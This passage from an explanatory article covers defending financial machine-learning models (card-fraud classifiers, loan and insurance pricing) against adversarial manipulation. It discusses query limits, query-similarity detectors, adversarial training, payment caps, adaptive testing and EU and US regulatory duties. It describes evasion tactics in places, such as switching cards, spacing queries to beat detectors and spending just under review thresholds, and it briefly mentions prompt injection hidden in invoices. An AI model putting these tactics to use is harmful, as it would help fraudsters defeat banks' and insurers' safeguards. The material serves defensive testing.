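The bank has to tell the shop whether it approved the payment, so that the shop knows whether to hand over the goods, but it can be vague about the reason for a refusal. A fraudster then can't tell whether the model, a rule or a wrong security code caused it. The EU's second Payment Services Directive limits how vague the bank can be, because a bank that refuses a payment order must normally notify the customer and, if possible, give its reasons. The bank could send those reasons to the cardholder's banking app instead of showing them on the checkout page, where a thief would see them.

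An insurer can hide even less, because a customer needs the exact price before buying. Rounding premiums to the nearest €50 would turn the earlier quotes of €552, €480 and €460 into €550, €500 and €450. The applicant could still see that a garage saves more than low mileage, and honest customers would pay up to €25 too much or too little.

Claims are easier to delay. If the insurer in the earlier example paid every claim on the fourteenth day, an attacker could no longer tell from the timing which ones its software flagged, but most honest claimants would wait 12 days longer.

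### Limiting and linking queries

A query limit works only if the insurer or bank counts something hard to replace. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, interviewed fraud experts to help estimate the cost to a fraudster of different changes. On their scale of 0 to 100, changing network details scores 3, faking a location scores 4, and switching to a completely different card scores 49. A limit per internet address is therefore easy to get around. A limit per card is stronger, but a fraudster with six cards could still run the toy search, so the bank would also have to count attempts per merchant, device or delivery address.

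Any limit on insurance quotes that is reasonable for customers would probably still let an attacker work out the prices. Five quotes were enough to work out all 12 prices in the earlier example, and a family comparing cars and levels of cover may well need more than five.

Instead of counting queries, a service can look for ones that resemble each other. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed this for image classifiers in 2019. The service stores recent queries and calculates each new query's average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

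d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − xⱼ‖,

where x₁ to xₖ are those neighbours. It flags the sender if d(x) is too small, because a search that makes many small changes produces a tight cluster of queries.

Legitimate financial records also form clusters, since thousands of customers may pay the same price for the same subscription. Attackers can also adapt by adjusting their search whenever the detector rejects a query, as Ryan Feng and colleagues did in 2023 to get past such detectors on image classifiers. An attacker who prepares the attack on a surrogate may send only one query, which leaves the detector nothing to compare. A cluster is therefore weak evidence of an attack, so asking for proof is more suitable than refusing. For example, an insurer might ask an applicant who has tried six different mileages for a photograph of the odometer.

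### Relying on facts the attacker can't set

Ignoring every field the attacker can change would make a model harder to manipulate, but it lowered accuracy by seven percentage points in the tests by Kireev and colleagues.

Identifying the fields a fraudster can't control is also harder than it seems. A thief can't edit a card's history but can switch to another card with a different history. Melo and colleagues simulated a new card, which restarted counts such as payments in the last 24 hours at 1. This was one of the most effective changes they tried. A bank should therefore ask whether an attacker can replace the card, device or account a history belongs to, as well as whether they can edit the history.

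Checking a submitted field against an outside record lets the model keep using that field. Auditors do this when they ask customers to confirm debts, and trading systems do it when they check the source of a news story. But the checks have to recover at least as much money as they cost. In the earlier quotes, falsely claiming low mileage saved the applicant €72. If 4% of applicants do this and a mileage check costs €3, checking everyone recovers an average of €2.88 per applicant, slightly less than the cost of the check. Checking only applicants who lowered their stated mileage between quotes would probably recover more than it costs.

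### Training on altered records

Adversarial training, which adds altered records to the training data with their correct labels, aims to find the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x̃ᵢ ∈ xᵢ + Δ of J(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Here xᵢ is an original record, yᵢ is its correct label, Δ is the set of permitted changes and J measures the model's error. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the altered record x̃ᵢ with the largest error. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the model to minimize its error on those altered records.

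Suppose the toy model blocks a €600 fraud at a new merchant. An attacker finds that the model accepts the same fraud at €400. Training on the altered fraud might lower the boundary from €450 to just below €400, and the bank would then also block honest payments between those two boundaries.

Melo and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, adapted this method to card payments. Their program changes only fields that a fraudster could influence, such as the amount, time, location and card, then works out what happens to the aggregated features:

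1. It takes a fraud from the training data and tries changes to these raw fields, within a limit on their total cost.
2. It updates the aggregates. If spending on the card in the last hour was 1,200 and the payment falls from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. When the time changes, exact recalculation is slow, so the program estimates some aggregates from averages or with a regression model.
3. It keeps changes that lower the fraud score.
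4. It adds the altered frauds to the training data, updates the model and attacks the new version. This repeats until performance under attack stops improving.

The private dataset contained about 34 million online payments from one payment network, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. It included only 5% of the cards that had no fraud, so the real fraud rate was lower. The model was LightGBM, which combines decision trees much as XGBoost does. Before adversarial training, it caught 58% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine payments.

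Performance here means the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a bank can't investigate many more alerts than that. Moderate attacks lowered the original model's performance by about 30%, and the strongest reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this loss, but it lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4–7%. In an earlier experiment on validation data, the chosen settings had lowered that performance by only about 1%, so a bank should measure the drop on later payments that it didn't use to choose the settings.

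Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters alter their payments to evade the model. Suppose the original model catches 580 of 1,000 ordinary frauds but only 406 of 1,000 altered ones, while the retrained model catches 551 of either kind. Retraining then catches more frauds overall only if more than a sixth of them are altered. Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023 that defending against a threat that isn't present may reduce accuracy without any benefit.

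The result is better evidence for banks than most, because the attack accounts for how aggregates depend on raw fields. But the researchers used the same search method for training and testing. The model may also have learned to recognise the program's estimates, since only altered frauds contained them. A tester could check this by running unaltered genuine payments through the same estimation step and seeing whether their fraud scores rise.

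A model trained against cheap changes, which excluded switching cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained against expensive changes. The bank therefore has to decide which attackers it is most worried about. Lunghi and colleagues call adversarial training "a highly incomplete defense" because protection against one type of change usually doesn't extend to others.

Some methods account for the attack while building the decision tree. Groot, which performed well on online payments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), checks which records could cross a threshold before choosing it. If a tree splits payments at €450 and fraudsters can lower amounts by €50, they can move frauds between €450 and €500 below the threshold. Groot counts these frauds as if they had moved, so it tends to choose thresholds that few frauds can cross.

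### Making a successful attack pay less

A bank can also reduce a fraudster's profit without improving the model at all. Suppose a stolen card costs c, the fraudster tries to buy goods worth a, the bank accepts with probability p, and the goods resell for a fraction k of their price. The expected profit from one attempt is

p · k · a − c.

In this invented example, a card costs €30 and goods resell for half their price. The last column assumes that the fraudster repeats the payment until one is refused, with the same chance of acceptance each time.

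| Payment | Chance of acceptance | Profit from one attempt | Profit from repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 80% | −€10 | €70 |
| €200 | 60% | €30 | €120 |
| €800 | 30% | €90 | €141 |

Without a cap on payments to new merchants, a fraudster who makes one attempt per card earns the most by trying a payment of €800, which brings in €90 on average. If the bank caps these payments at €200 unless the cardholder confirms them, the fraudster can earn at most €30 on average. The bank's expected loss per attempt falls from €240 to €120, even though the attack success rate doubles from 30% to 60%. A tester who reported only the success rate would conclude that the cap had made the bank less safe.

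A cap on each payment does much less against a fraudster who keeps using the card, reducing the fraudster's profit only from €141 to €120. A cap of €200 on the card's total spending at new merchants works better. Splitting the €200 into four payments of €50 would then earn the fraudster about €29, roughly the same as one payment of €200.

Requiring confirmation burdens honest customers, who may abandon a purchase such as a €500 washing machine. It also doesn't stop criminals who persuade the cardholder to approve the payment.

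A hold gives the bank or customer time to notice a fraud before the money leaves. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours more than usual. If the fraudster had to wait 72 hours for the result of each step, a six-step search would take 18 days. Holds suit bank transfers better than shop purchases, where the customer leaves with the goods.

Human review of large payments has a similar weakness to a cap, because a fraudster who learns that reviews start at €500 can spend €499. Reviewing a random sample of smaller payments makes staying below the threshold riskier but uses investigators' time. Limits on a trading agent's positions also reduce what an attacker can gain, even when the agent trades on false news.

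### How a weak test flatters a defence

Suppose the bank with rounded scores hires a tester, who runs ZOO from €600 in steps of €1. The scores at €599 and €601 are both 0.6, so the search never moves and the tester reports that the attack failed. A larger step or a bisection would have found the boundary.

Researchers have made this mistake many times. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on making the gradient hard to use. Their improved attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the defence in mind.

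In finance, the loan model that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained resisted their gradient attack but still usually failed against MoEvA2. Two of the three guided searches that Melo and colleagues tried beat random search only at the highest cost limit they compared, so a tester who used only those two would have overstated the model's robustness.

An adaptive test starts from the reason the defence is supposed to work and looks for an attack to which that reason doesn't apply.

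| Defence | Weak test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | Estimate slopes from tiny changes | Use larger changes or bisection |
| Detection of related queries | Send many similar records in a row | Space the queries out or use a surrogate |
| Adversarial training | Reuse old altered records or the training attack | Run a different search on the retrained model |
| Payment cap | Repeat the original large payments | Choose the most profitable payments under the cap |

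The tester should also check that the attack works. Allowing larger changes should never lower the success rate, and with no limit on the changes, the rate should approach 100%. If it levels off well below that, the attack is probably faulty.

### What the law and supervisors require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and data poisoning. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or the number of queries a system must withstand.

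*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both deliberate attacks and natural changes in data. The Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, under cybersecurity. A lender that tests its model only with random noise has therefore not tested it against the attacks that the Act covers under cybersecurity.

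These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has one category for credit and one for insurance.

| Use | Is it in the credit or insurance category? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit category excludes it |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
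| Pricing car insurance | No |
| Handling insurance claims only | No, according to a law firm's reading of draft guidelines |
| Audit analytics, news sentiment and trading | No |

The interpretation on claims comes from William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*. It interprets draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that they aren't binding. So most of the models in the published attacks, including card-fraud classifiers, fall outside these two categories.

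The duties for credit and insurance systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to systems put into use before that date only if their design changes significantly after it. Companies that follow the official European standards will be presumed to comply, but the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

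US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, isn't binding and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. It recommends testing models before use, monitoring them and comparing their outputs with real outcomes, but it doesn't mention adversarial attacks.

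Comparing a model's outputs with outcomes can miss a successful attack, because a fraud that nobody discovers looks like a genuine payment in the bank's records. Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank without the code has roughly the access of a black-box attacker with a large query budget, so query-based attacks suit this testing.

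In December 2023, the NAIC issued a model bulletin that individual US states can adopt. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI systems, including validation and testing. In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI systems in insurance that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The opinion also covers robustness and cybersecurity.

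The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy that provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its terms, altering a payment is evasion, planting insurance records is poisoning, and hiding instructions in an invoice is indirect prompt injection. Classifying an attack doesn't show how many queries it needs or whether the altered record is valid.

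### What a test report should contain

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to complying with the Act, lists documented accuracy, error rates and limits as evidence, along with recorded robustness tests. To judge a claim about attacks, a reader also needs to know:

1. **The system.** Which version of the model, threshold, rules and human checks did the test include?
2. **The attacker.** What data and knowledge did the attacker have, what did each query return, and what would it cost in real use?
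3. **The records.** Which fields could the attack change, which rules did the altered records have to obey, and who checked any rewritten text?
4. **The attacks.** Which searches did the tester run, and which of them did the tester adapt to the defence?
5. **The count.** How many records did the model classify correctly before the attack, and how many became valid records that gave the attacker the desired answer? How many did random changes of the same size fool?
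6. **The queries.** How many did the attack use, including those for training a surrogate, and how many ended in a refusal?
7. **The damage.** How much money was at risk, and how did the ranking of frauds change?
8. **The cost of the defence.** How many more honest customers did it block, delay or charge the wrong price?
9. **The limits.** How uncertain are the figures, what did the tester leave out, and which changes to the model would require a new test?

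An invented result might read: "The model originally caught 400 of the test frauds. The adapted attack got 52 of them accepted as valid payments (13%, 95% confidence interval 10% to 17%), using at most 20 accept-or-block decisions per fraud and changing only the amount, time and merchant. Random changes of the same size got 31 accepted. The 52 payments were worth €9,400. The defence blocked 6 more legitimate payments per 10,000 than the previous model."
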